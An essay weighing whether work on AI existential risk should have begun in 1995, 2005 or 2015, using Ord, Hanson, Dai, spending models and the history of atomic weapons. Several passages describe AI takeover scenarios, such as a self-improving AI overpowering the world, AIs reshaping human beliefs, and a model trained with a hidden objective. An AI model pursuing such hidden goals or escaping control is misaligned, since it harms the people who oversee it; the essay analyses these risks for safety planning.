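# Should work on existential risk from AI have begun in 1995, 2005 or 2015?

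## The question and how to judge an answer

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could otherwise have achieved. A few scientists raised it from the 1950s on, but hardly anyone treated it as a research problem before 2000, and it reached mainstream AI research only around 2015. Some people argue that AI researchers and people worried about AI should have begun working on the risk decades before most of them did.

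Geoffrey Hinton's research since the 1980s underlies much of today's AI. In December 2024, days before he received the Nobel Prize in physics, he told reporters that he wished he had thought about safety earlier, but that in the same circumstances he would do the same research again (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). Both remarks can be true because "should have" has more than one meaning.

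Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Experts use the term so differently that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks it confuses more than it clarifies. She prefers "human-level AI", because the vaguer phrase prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The central fear is that an AGI will pursue something else and people will no longer be able to stop it. Timelines are estimates of when AGI, or some other AI that changes the world as much, will arrive. A good timeline spreads its probability over many years instead of naming a single year. Timelines still vary a great deal. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for example, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

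### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version is that a few people should have worked on the risk, and by 2015 almost nobody who had thought about it disagreed. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) relays the blogger Scott Alexander's review of public statements by prominent AI researchers. Sceptics and believers agreed that a couple of bright people should probably start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. They differed only in which of these points they stressed. Alexander picked researchers with strong views on record, so his review is no guide to the typical researcher, who may have had no view. But it does show how little the mild version requires. A few salaries cost little, and even a small chance that the work would help could justify them.

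A stronger claim is that far more people should have worked on it. Someone can consistently accept the mild version and reject this one, because those people and that money had other uses. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, made this objection in 2015 after a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He feared that the movement, which could help the world's poorest people, was becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that did not exist. He retracted the objection in 2026, but a reader who replied to him still thought the movement might have done more good if it had kept to providing malaria nets and helping caged hens.

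The most demanding version of the claim is that the AI field itself should have changed direction, with researchers giving up or postponing lines of work that were starting to succeed. Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that if he had never been around, things might have been delayed "a week or two". He may be too modest, but whatever the right figure, the reasoning holds only for one person at a time, because colleagues would fill the gap. Each researcher can therefore be right that quitting alone would have changed little, even though the field could have changed a lot by quitting together.

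All of this assumes that the risk is large enough to matter, which some people deny. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because the scenario needs dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence and society develop over the long run, and because a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits before it could escape control. On this view, researchers will also reach natural checkpoints along the way, where they can reduce the danger by fixing the harms present at the time. If that is right, a few people studying the risk early would have done no harm, but a large early effort to prevent extinction would have been a mistake.

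### Judging by the evidence then and by the outcome

A family that pays $1,000 a year for thirty years to insure a house that never burns down has chosen well, given the evidence they had. A fire was possible and would have ruined them, and nobody could have known in the first year that it would never happen. Judged only by the outcome, they wasted $30,000, and neighbours who bought no insurance and had no fire came out ahead through luck.

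Insurance can also be a bad buy on the evidence. If the family had good reason to think that the insurer would never pay, the premium was foolish however likely the fire. The equivalent for AI is research that would have been useless by the time anybody built AGI, and much of the disagreement about 1995 and 2005 is really about this and not about the size of the danger. (The comparison breaks down in one respect. Insurance pays out after a fire, and nobody collects after an extinction, so early work on AI has to make the fire less likely. It is closer to rewiring the house.)

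The moral philosopher Derek Parfit drew a finer distinction, described in *Not knowing everything that matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act that is wrong in the fact-relative sense is one that would be wrong if we knew all the morally relevant facts. An act that is wrong in the belief-relative sense is one that would be wrong if our actual beliefs about those facts were true. An act that is wrong in the evidence-relative sense is one that would be wrong if the facts were as the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe.

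Hinton's defence of himself is mostly belief-relative. He feels no "guilty regret", which he defines as regret for doing something you knew at the time you should not do. In an interview quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he said that he, like most people, had thought AI smarter than humans was "way off". That belief explains why he did not work on safety, but the evidence may not have supported such confidence. The claim that people should have started earlier is most interesting when it means that the evidence of the day, read with care, already gave them reason to act.

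People find it hard to judge a decision by the evidence available at the time rather than by its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described other people's medical decisions and gambles for money to subjects and told them how each had turned out. The subjects rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication of it with 692 people recruited online, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), again found that people rated the same decision higher when it turned out well. Anyone who looks back at 1995 from 2026 could make the same error. The rapid progress of AI makes the people who worried early look wise, but they would look like cranks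 on the same evidence if neural networks had stalled in 2016.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed how confident someone must be that AGI is coming before it makes sense to prepare. He was responding to a physicist who doubted that AI would soon replace scientists and pointed out that progress might stall for thirty years. Byrnes agreed that it might, but called "no guarantee" the wrong threshold. In his view, nobody can be 95% sure that AGI is more than thirty years away, and a person who puts the odds at even should be preparing, much as people would if they gave even odds to an alien invasion in their lifetime. By the same reasoning, a researcher in 1995 had enough cause for concern if they lacked good grounds for being nearly certain that AGI would not arrive by 2025, even if they did not believe it was near. But Byrnes's argument does not identify any work worth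 doing in 1995, and without such work the concern would not justify spending anything.

### An outcome that is still open

Judging by the outcome has a further problem here, which is that most of the outcome has yet to happen. What people do know is that AI improved much faster than most of them expected. Looking back in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews wrote that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding, and he has since concluded that such institutions predict the future less well than he had thought. (He now works for a foundation that his 2015 self had covered as a reporter, and which had already taken an interest in catastrophic risks.)

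AI systems have improved greatly since 2015, when no one could build one that would pass an eighth-grade science test. Byrnes puts the first success in 2019. By 2025 systems were solving some of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, and fixing most of the bugs in SWE-bench, a test made from real software projects. The best systems of late 2026 are stronger still. Alignment and the means of checking it remain imperfect. One of the replies to Matthews cites an experiment in which several teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Interpretability tools, which let researchers examine a model's inner workings, helped teams that had access to the model and its training data. A team that could only put questions to the model failed. Another reader found the experiment too artificial to prove much.

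Matthews conceded that he was wrong about how important AI would become, but this doesn't settle whether the people who started early made anyone safer, because neither a catastrophe nor a safe transition to AGI has happened. One of his readers, who had once thought AI "a nothingburger", made the same distinction. Another reader observed that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

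Even knowing how AGI turns out will not fully settle the question. If it goes well, the risk may have been small, or the precautions may have worked. A catastrophe will not prove that another thousand researchers in 2005 would have prevented it. For now the evidence has to come from intermediate results, such as whether AI developers use a method that somebody invented early, or whether people who trained early went on to do good work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an institute can grow, hire well and publish a great deal without making a catastrophe any less likely. Some of its results would also have come anyway, since companies have their own reasons to want AI products that behave as intended.

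### Four kinds of early work

"Working on the risk" covers several activities, and the case for starting early differs between them.

Direct research is technical work on making AI systems safe, such as finding out how a system could come to pursue the wrong goal and designing ways to prevent or detect it. This work is difficult when AGI is decades off because nobody knows how AGI will work, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness.

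Field-building increases the number, skill or resources of the people who will work on the problem later. It includes scholarships, workshops, and the training programmes that now bring newcomers into AI safety. It depends less on guessing the design of future systems, since trained people can change what they study, but it does depend on those people staying interested.

Much of the early preparation that advocates wanted was work on rules and institutions. Toner recalls that, besides safety research, they called for an international consensus on which AI systems are too dangerous to build or deploy, and for better security at the leading companies so that adversaries could not steal their systems. They wanted to begin at once because all this could take years or decades. Early preparation also includes preparing the public. The post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for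 this moment?* (2023) credits the safety community with years of technical research and outreach to experts, but complains that nobody had used the previous 10 or 15 years to prepare tools and plans for persuading everyone else once the wider public began to listen in spring 2023.

Steering AI research toward safer designs goes further than direct research on safety, because it means changing what AI developers build. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded a research centre there in 2016 whose main purpose is to ensure that AI systems benefit humans. In TIME's profile *Stuart Russell*, he describes a race between developing general-purpose AI and learning how to make it safe, and thinks it increasingly likely that the AI will come first. Steering could change which comes first. It is also the only kind of work that outsiders can urge but not do themselves, because the people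 who build AI have to carry it out.

### Five questions for each date

The years 1995, 2005 and 2015 differ in almost everything that bears on the claim, so each needs its own answers to the same questions:

- What did people know about AI and its dangers?
- Who was already working on the risk?
- What did forecasts say about when AGI would come, and how much trust did they deserve?
- What could someone have done with the tools, money and audience of the time?
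- How much of that work would have lasted until it was needed?

The last of these is where hindsight is most useful and also most likely to mislead. We now know which approaches to AI succeeded and which early ideas survived the change, but a researcher in 1995 could only have guessed. A project may therefore have been a sensible bet even if it came to nothing, and a lucky guess about neural networks would not have been good judgement.

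Who was working at the time also determines whom the claim can fairly accuse. "The safety community", meaning the researchers, funders and organisations that deliberately work on AI risk, did not exist in 1995, so it can't be blamed for inaction then, though people often aim the claim at it. *Timeline of AI safety* lists only fiction and the speculation of a few scientists for 1950 to 2000, and places the birth of the field between 2000 and 2012. If anyone should have acted in 1995, it was AI researchers and the governments and companies that funded them, because they had the skills, the posts and the money.

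They remain part of the answer in 2015, when a safety community did exist. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, says that when reporters asked Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun about the danger, all three leaders of deep learning played it down. The writer suspects they did not want to spoil the moment when their long-neglected methods had begun to work. That motive is a guess by someone on the other side of the argument, but few people were better placed to change what the field worked on than those three.

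## When early work on a distant risk is worth more than late work

Whether a person-year of work on AI risk would have been worth more in 1995 or in 2025 depends on what the person did with it. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) gives one reason to leave work on a distant risk until later and four reasons to begin sooner.

### Ord's five factors

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing from a distance how likely a threat is, what form it will take and what would stop it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that she had studied the wrong part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Nobody could fault her for failing to foresee this, but Ord thinks people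 could fault her for relying on luck when she might have waited until she knew more. That criticism applies however her work turned out, because she knew at the time that she was guessing.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting is Ord's name for work that points an effort in a better direction, such as discovering that a movement is training specialists in one risk when it will need generalists. A wrong course wastes more effort the longer people follow it. Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability, such as a degree taken at the start of a career rather than near the end, or a change that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. Growth means work that yields more work later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can grow faster than that for a time, because recruits bring in other recruits, and Ord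 thinks one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Serial depth, the number of steps that must be taken one after another, also favours starting early. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. If making AI safe takes a long chain of discoveries, each depending on the last, then more money later cannot make up for a late start. Of Ord's factors, this is the only one that favours early direct research for its own sake, and the one he is least sure of. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the effort wasted by working on the wrong problem.

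Ord also guessed that direct research done decades ahead could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Work on growth or course setting could plausibly have ten times as much value if done early. If both guesses are right, the options for spending an early hour differ in value by a factor of a hundred. Ord did not derive either number from data, and he said that quantitative models might improve on his account.

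Ord based his advice for AI on a then-recent survey of experts, which had medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. He therefore expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into building and steering the field, and leaving more of the direct research for the decades after that. Someone in 1995 or 2005 who expected a longer wait would have had even more reason to postpone direct research.

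Ord allowed exceptions for early research that could show whether the risk was credible, or earn enough academic respect to draw in many more researchers. Such research could also help a movement raise money and keep its members, which would be hard with only abstractions to offer. Ord counts all of these as benefits to course setting and growth, but they matter a great deal in an empty field. A recruiter in 1995 would have had almost nothing to show a talented student, so a few good papers might have been the best field-building available, even if every result in them later proved useless.

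### How growth can make up for poor aim

Suppose a person can spend one year either building the field now or doing direct research in twenty years, when everyone can see what the problem is. If field-building compounds at 10% a year, one person-year now grows to 1.1^20, or about 6.7 person-years, by then. At 20% a year, it grows to about 38.

Nearsightedness lowers the probability, p, that those later workers are working on the right problem. Starting early is better if p × (1 + g)^20 is more than 1, where g is the yearly growth rate. With 10% growth, p has to exceed about 15%, and with 20% growth, about 3%. So someone with only a vague idea of the danger could still have had good reason to start, provided the growth was real.

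This comparison overstates the value of starting early in one way, because it ignores the money a person can save while waiting. If savings double over the twenty years, as in Ord's more optimistic figure, a person-year of early work has to be worth more than two person-years of later work. The thresholds rise to about 30% and 5%.

The growth rates are harder to defend. At 20% a year, one person-year becomes 237 after thirty years, which is not believable. Movements run out of people who are easy to interest, members leave, and some movements collapse. The table shows how much each of these changes the result, using invented but moderate rates.

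| What happens over 20 years | Person-years at the end | Chance of good aim needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth throughout | 6.7 | 15% |
| 20% growth throughout | 38 | 3% |
| 20% growth for 10 years, then a plateau | 6.2 | 16% |
| 10% growth, but 5% of people leave each year | 2.4 | 41% |
| 10% growth, with a 3% chance of collapse each year | 3.7 | 27% |

A plateau reduces the value of early work more than the table suggests. If the field would have reached the same size anyway, an early start only adds a few years with a bigger field. Ord suggests treating such cases as self-improvement. Learning to raise $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000 is valuable to an organisation, but the gain doesn't keep multiplying. The calculation also counts everyone who joins later as a result of early recruiting, although many of them would have joined anyway once AI became impressive. If half would have,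 the required chance of good aim doubles.

Drift is harder to quantify. A movement that grows quickly may change its core values or become more likely to collapse, which is why Ord warns against building one as fast as possible. If its values change, the later workers will no longer care about the original problem, and p will fall even if there are many of them. Even so, at moderate growth rates, early field-building remains worthwhile despite a fair amount of bad luck, because it has a multiplier that early direct research lacks.

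### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, thinks that even field-building can start much too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He thinks they could have founded a field of nuclear safety, but that doing so would have been absurd. In his view, people should start building a field when the time left before they need it is roughly the time it takes to build. If they have ten times that long, he thinks starting now is crazy.

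Hanson's main argument against early technical work is that people control systems by knowing their details. Engineers who check the design of a nuclear plant consider what happens if a pipe bursts, if a strut breaks, or if both fail together. Many of these failures never occur, so Hanson accepts that people can usefully study problems in advance. But the engineers are working from a particular design, and they could not do the same with a vague description of some future power source. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) adds that money invested now, rather than spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later, when there is more to analyse.

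Hanson makes one large exception, for progress that comes in sudden lumps. Suppose the average wait for AGI is two centuries. If AGI could appear without warning in any year, the chance that it appears next year is half a percent, which Hanson agrees is high enough to act on. If AGI instead needs thousands of small advances, it will take about two centuries, perhaps 10% more or less, and the next few decades are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, argued for an extreme version of the sudden case, known as "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overpowers the rest of the world before anyone can respond.

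Hanson thinks history counts against foom. Most innovation consists of many small improvements with an occasional bigger one. The best locomotives have improved partly in jumps since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total gain. Citations to academic papers are equally concentrated in every field, and the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total.

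If AI advances in the ordinary way, he expects competing suppliers to sell systems of similar ability, and ordinary controls to limit the harm. A taxi company whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would notice and replace it. Owners already have ways to deal with the danger that managers or generals will stop obeying them. Liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders.

He also sees a downside to warning people too soon. For fifty years enthusiasts have said it is time to colonise space, and the public has learned to ignore them. If people spend decades hearing that dangerous AI is about to arrive, they may react too late when it does.

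Hanson still thinks some people should work on AI risk, because somebody always has to be asking whether it is time to start, and they can't ask it well without doing some of the work. Perhaps 100 people would be enough, or even 10. He therefore supports the mildest version of the claim but opposes the stronger ones.

More recently Hanson has tried to explain why others disagree with him. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, quotes him as saying that some people "other" the AIs more than he does, meaning that they fear AIs as outsiders and want to control them. Hanson continued this theme in a September 2026 post called "Don't Other AIs". But a fear with a bad motive can still be well founded, and this explanation does not bear on when work should begin. His case for waiting still rests on the arguments of 2019 and 2022.

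### How well the case for waiting holds up

Much of that case depends on a forecast. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of his two interviewers for *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, suggested that this explained a lot of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk. Hanson distrusted the 40 or 50 years that AI researchers usually gave, because in one survey they put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far off as the date when computers could do nearly everything. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years and to project from there.

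Progress since 2019 has made a century look far too long. His method was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it was fragile because, as he said himself, past experience is a guide only if the tools, people and incentives stay much the same. In 2019 deep learning was already changing all three. The inconsistent survey answers were a reason not to put much trust in any date, including a late one.

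If AGI may be less than a century away, Hanson's rule about fields leads to different advice. AI safety took about fifteen years to go from its first organisations around 2000 to mainstream attention around 2015. By Hanson's standard, people should therefore begin building such a field at least fifteen years before they need it. Someone in 2005 who saw a real chance of AGI by 2025 had at most five years to spare. The year-1000 example shows that a field can start far too early, but not that 2005 was too early.

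The argument about lumps also has a gap. Hanson mentions a finding that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used, and he takes this as evidence that progress is smooth. But if ability follows computing power, and companies suddenly buy much more of it, ability can rise very fast without any conceptual breakthrough. People preparing for AGI care about how many years of warning they get, and even smooth progress can leave them with only a few.

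Hanson also assumes that problems will appear early and on a small scale, as they do with cars, where most crashes are minor and engineers can learn from each one. *contra hanson on ai risk* questions this because developers do not know what a model can do before or during training, or even for a while afterwards, so an organisation training a new kind of model may not notice how able it is becoming. If so, some small failures will go unnoticed. Earlier work might not have fixed this, because testing what models can do requires having models to test.

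His point about concrete designs holds up best. It is much the same as Ord's point about nearsightedness, and it counts heavily against a large programme of direct research in 1995 but much less against field-building.

### Reasons for urgency without a sudden takeover

Hanson wrote that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now. In August 2017, the computer engineer Wei Dai then drafted *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which gave four other reasons, any one of which might be enough.

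Dai argued that property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AIs, even if many AIs advance together and none of them takes over alone. That possibility makes the stakes high even without a foom, but it doesn't show that early work would help. Hanson objects to several similar arguments on these grounds. He says a bad outcome is a reason to spend more on the problem at some point, but not to spend it now unless later opportunities will be lacking.

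Dai's point about competition does imply a deadline. Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them from drifting, may add a lot to the cost of designing and running it. If the first human-level AIs that companies deploy lack those values, safer but more expensive ones may never catch up. People would then need a cheap enough method before deployment, which could come well before any visible disaster. One commenter on Dai's post replied that controllability is already part of the design process because an uncontrollable AI is useless. That is true of AI that obviously misbehaves. Another commenter distinguished this easier control problem from full alignment of values, which is probably much harder and whose absence customers may not notice.

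The other two reasons are that people may have less time to learn. AIs might take over the economy at a pace that is slow by their standards but fast by human ones, leaving people with a small share before they have solved alignment. Or superintelligent systems might soon follow human-level ones and be able to change what people believe and value, through propaganda or persuasive philosophy, so that a person would need a trustworthy AI of equal ability for protection. Both are reasons to have answers ready in time, but how early people need to start depends on how long the answers take to find.

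Hanson replied that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not on time. Several commenters disagreed. One compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have done it in Einstein's place and that fifty Einsteins would not have done it fifty times as fast. Another said this was the most common view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. A third guessed that a software project's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. On that formula, finishing in half the time requires squaring the size of the team, for example from 100 people to 10,000. The same commenter made an exception for the case where safety needs a single breakthrough that a small group could make. Many independent groups could then search at once, and the chance of success would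 grow with their number.

These are rival guesses about serial depth, the factor that Ord trusted least, and nobody in the exchange had data that could settle it. Dai made the strongest claim for early work, writing that even if AGI is a century or more away, the safest approaches may require answers to hard philosophical problems that could take just as long, and that starting after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and thought that people could do a lot of useful work once they saw the systems. If Dai is right, 1995 was already a late start. But Dai offered the argument only as a possibility, and it holds only if the philosophical problems can be solved in a century but not in a decade, and if AI developers would use the solutions.

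Dai's reply about money is more convincing. A funder can invest money now and have more later, but putting off alignment research doesn't produce more researchers later. Dai expected money to be plentiful once the warning signs were clear and qualified people to remain scarce, so an extra dollar saved for that moment would buy little. This turns Hanson's financial argument into a case for training people early, provided they are still available and interested when the money comes.

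Another argument in the same discussion is that early money should go to the futures that later money will not reach. Suppose a sudden takeover and a gradual arrival are equally likely, and that in the gradual case funders will provide ten times as much once they see evidence. A donor who acts before the evidence should then prepare for the sudden case, because later donors will take care of the gradual one. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. It means early workers should not simply prepare for whatever they think most likely, but the sudden case is also the one in which they know least about the system they are preparing for.

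Stuart Russell's comparison with an alien fleet answers people who think a danger decades away needs no attention. If a more advanced civilisation sent word that its ships would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not wait until they were in orbit to think about it. The comparison concerns how near a threat must be before people prepare, whereas Byrnes's alien invasion, in the previous section, concerned how likely it must be. Russell makes a persuasive case that distance in time alone is a poor reason to ignore a danger.

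The comparison with an alien fleet is weaker against Hanson. The message establishes that the aliens exist and roughly when they will come, but nobody in 1995 had comparable evidence about AGI. The fleet also arrives all at once, while AI arrives in versions that people can examine along the way, so the comparison assumes that AI progress will be lumpy, which Hanson disputes. A government that knew a fleet was coming would still know little about how to meet it. If it were sensible, it would probably begin with telescopes and training programmes, and put off designing defences until it knew something about the ships. That is close to Ord's order of work. In one respect the case for early action is stronger for AI than for the fleet, because humans are building AI and could build it differently.

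### Two models of how fast to spend

Two mathematical models give different answers about how a fund devoted to AI safety should divide its spending over time. In both, money left in the fund earns a return, but AGI might arrive before the fund has bought enough research.

Michael Dickens, who writes about when philanthropists should give, built the simpler model for *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* It has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, the median date of AGI, the median amount of research spending needed to make AGI safe, and the uncertainty around each median. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend on research, aiming to maximise the expected value of the outcome. If total research spending is below the amount needed when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the outcome's value is the logarithm of the money left over,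 so each doubling of that money adds the same amount of value.

In what Dickens calls a toy model, the best plan while AGI is very unlikely within the decade is to spend nothing and invest the whole fund. Within a few decades of the median date for AGI, the best spending rate is about 30% of the fund per decade, or 3% a year, and it falls again if that date passes without AGI. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Even if the median is only ten years away, the best rate is no more than 5% a year. Dickens says the model mainly confirms the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending.

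Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built something much more detailed, with around 40 adjustable numbers. Their fund buys two things. Research includes knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence is the degree of control that the fund and its allies have over how AGI develops, through personal contacts or through policy. Together the two make up preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The fund tries to maximise

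U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year. The discount covers other disasters, and anything else that would make the work useless before AGI comes.

For 2022 to 2030, their best guesses gave these approximate average spending rates, as a share of the fund per year:

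| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Compared with spending 4% a year for ever, the best schedule improved the result by 39% if the median date for AGI was 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% if the median was 2050 and the problem was hard. In the model, the exact rate of spending therefore matters little when AGI is far off and safety is hard to achieve.

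Their inputs deserve caution. Cook supplied the estimates and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". They assumed that the fund would at first grow by 20% a year. Their estimate of the money available to effective altruists, about $32 billion, included $17 billion belonging to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. A funder who invests money to spend later has to allow for losses like that as well as for returns.

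The two models differ most clearly over the value of leftover money. Dickens gives it value, so every dollar spent on safety has a cost even when it helps. In Cook and Corlouer's model, only AGI going well has value, so money left after that is worth nothing. When Dickens gave leftover capital no value in an earlier draft, the fund in his model spent a much larger share each decade and, under some conditions, everything at once.

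They also disagree about how much research a fund can buy at once. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a fund can save for decades and then buy everything it needs. In Cook and Corlouer's model, doubling a year's research spending yields only 23% more progress that year. Spending $10 million in one year therefore produces about twice as much research as spending $1 million in one year, while spending $1 million a year for ten years produces ten times as much, ignoring any research that goes out of date. Under this assumption, the first dollars spent in any year are so productive that the best plan spends something every year. This difference accounts for much of the contrast between Dickens's long stretches without spending and Cook and Corlouer's steady spending.

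Cook and Corlouer also let the fund buy influence, which becomes more expensive as others compete for it. They guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% of the influence it had bought in 2015. This favours spending early, although influence also fades, with a half-life of about three years in their estimates. Research loses its value more slowly, but Cook guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. This is in effect a rough estimate of nearsightedness, and its lower end is below Ord's guess of a tenth.

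### The two rules at the three dates

Neither Dickens nor Cook and Corlouer applied their models to the past, so the following extrapolates from their results. This requires a median date for AGI as estimated in 1995, 2005 and 2015. The 2015 estimate comes from the survey Ord used, and the earlier two are only illustrative.

| Year | Assumed AGI median | Dickens's rule | Cook and Corlouer's rule |
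|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2045 to 2095 | Spend nothing, invest everything | Spend a little, probably under 5% a year |
| 2005 | 2050 | Spend nothing or almost nothing yet | Spend a little, perhaps about 5% a year |
| 2015 | 2040 to 2050 | Start spending, up to about 3% a year | Spend about 5% to 15% a year |

The rules are closest on 2015, when a fund following either one would spend more than a token amount, though the amounts differ. The Cook and Corlouer entries for 1995 and 2005 are uncertain because the medians for those years lie further ahead than any they tested. They also found that a fund with $400 million, a tenth of what they assumed, should save more at first so it can later afford the steep part of the S-curve. Any fund in 1995 would have had far less than $400 million.

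A bigger difficulty is that both rules give spending as a share of a fund, and in 1995 there was no fund, so five percent of it would have been nothing. Cook and Corlouer date the first spending on safety research to 2005 and the first on influence to 2015. Neither rule covers whether someone should have tried to raise the money.

When a reader asked what would happen if the scarce resource were people, Dickens assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that recruiting returned 20% a year, and that the median date was 2050, about three decades away. Under those assumptions, the best plan was to put everyone into building capacity until 2050, and then to put about 30% of each decade's labour into direct research. Dickens was not sure he had modelled this correctly, and the 20% return is the same generous rate that turned one person-year into 38. Still, the result puts capacity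 building before direct research, as Ord's advice does, and it fits 1995 and 2005 better than any rule about spending a fund.

Both rules also depend on the accuracy of the median they use. A planner who estimated in 1995 that AGI was a century away and never revised that date would, under Dickens's rule, have spent nothing by now and still be planning to start in 2045.

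## What early action achieved against other technological risks

Someone deciding in 1995 whether to work on AI risk could look at some results from past efforts instead of relying on models of growth and spending. Scientists had warned of dangerous technologies before, and a few had tried to act well ahead of the danger.

### Atomic weapons before anyone could build one

By 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford had shown that atoms hold more than a million times as much energy as any source then known on Earth. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the idea to one of Soddy's books. *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach* (Trenn, 1979) quotes a 1915 warning in which Soddy asked people to imagine the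 First World War fought with such an explosive. Soddy thought scientists might discover it in time for the next generation to use, and the United States bombed Hiroshima thirty years later.

Soddy's forecast was among the best made of any technology, but he found nothing useful to do with it. He urged other scientists to think about the consequences of their work and hoped that control of atomic energy would come slowly. He then decided that the root of the problem was the money system and campaigned for decades to reform it. Chemists lost respect for him as a result, and economists never came to respect him. Nobody yet knew how to release the energy, so nobody could say which experiments to stop or which materials to guard. This is an extreme case of what Ord calls nearsightedness.

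In an interview in August 1914, which the New Zealand Herald's *Radio Activity* reported, Rutherford called Wells's atomic bombs a dream of the future, because nobody had found any way to change the rate at which radioactive atoms give off energy. In September 1933 he dismissed hopes of getting power from the atom as "moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) defends that remark, which people often quote as a blunder. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, which is a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. He was right about the methods he knew, but he had much weaker grounds for confidence about methods that nobody had thought of yet.

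Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, thought of one that same autumn. By his own account, he was pondering Rutherford's remark at the time. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would cause two more, so the number of reactions would double at every step. About eighty doublings would use up every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

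Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. He applied for a patent in 1934 and had the British government keep it secret, but the historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it described neither a bomb nor a workable reactor. The design relied on carbon, beryllium and hypothetical clusters of neutrons, and one of the proposed reactions would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks that until 1939 it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard as something of a crank.

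In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists told him his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

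In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission, and saw that this might be the reaction he was missing. His five-year head start gave him almost no scientific lead. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction independently within about a week. But only Szilard had already considered what to do about it.

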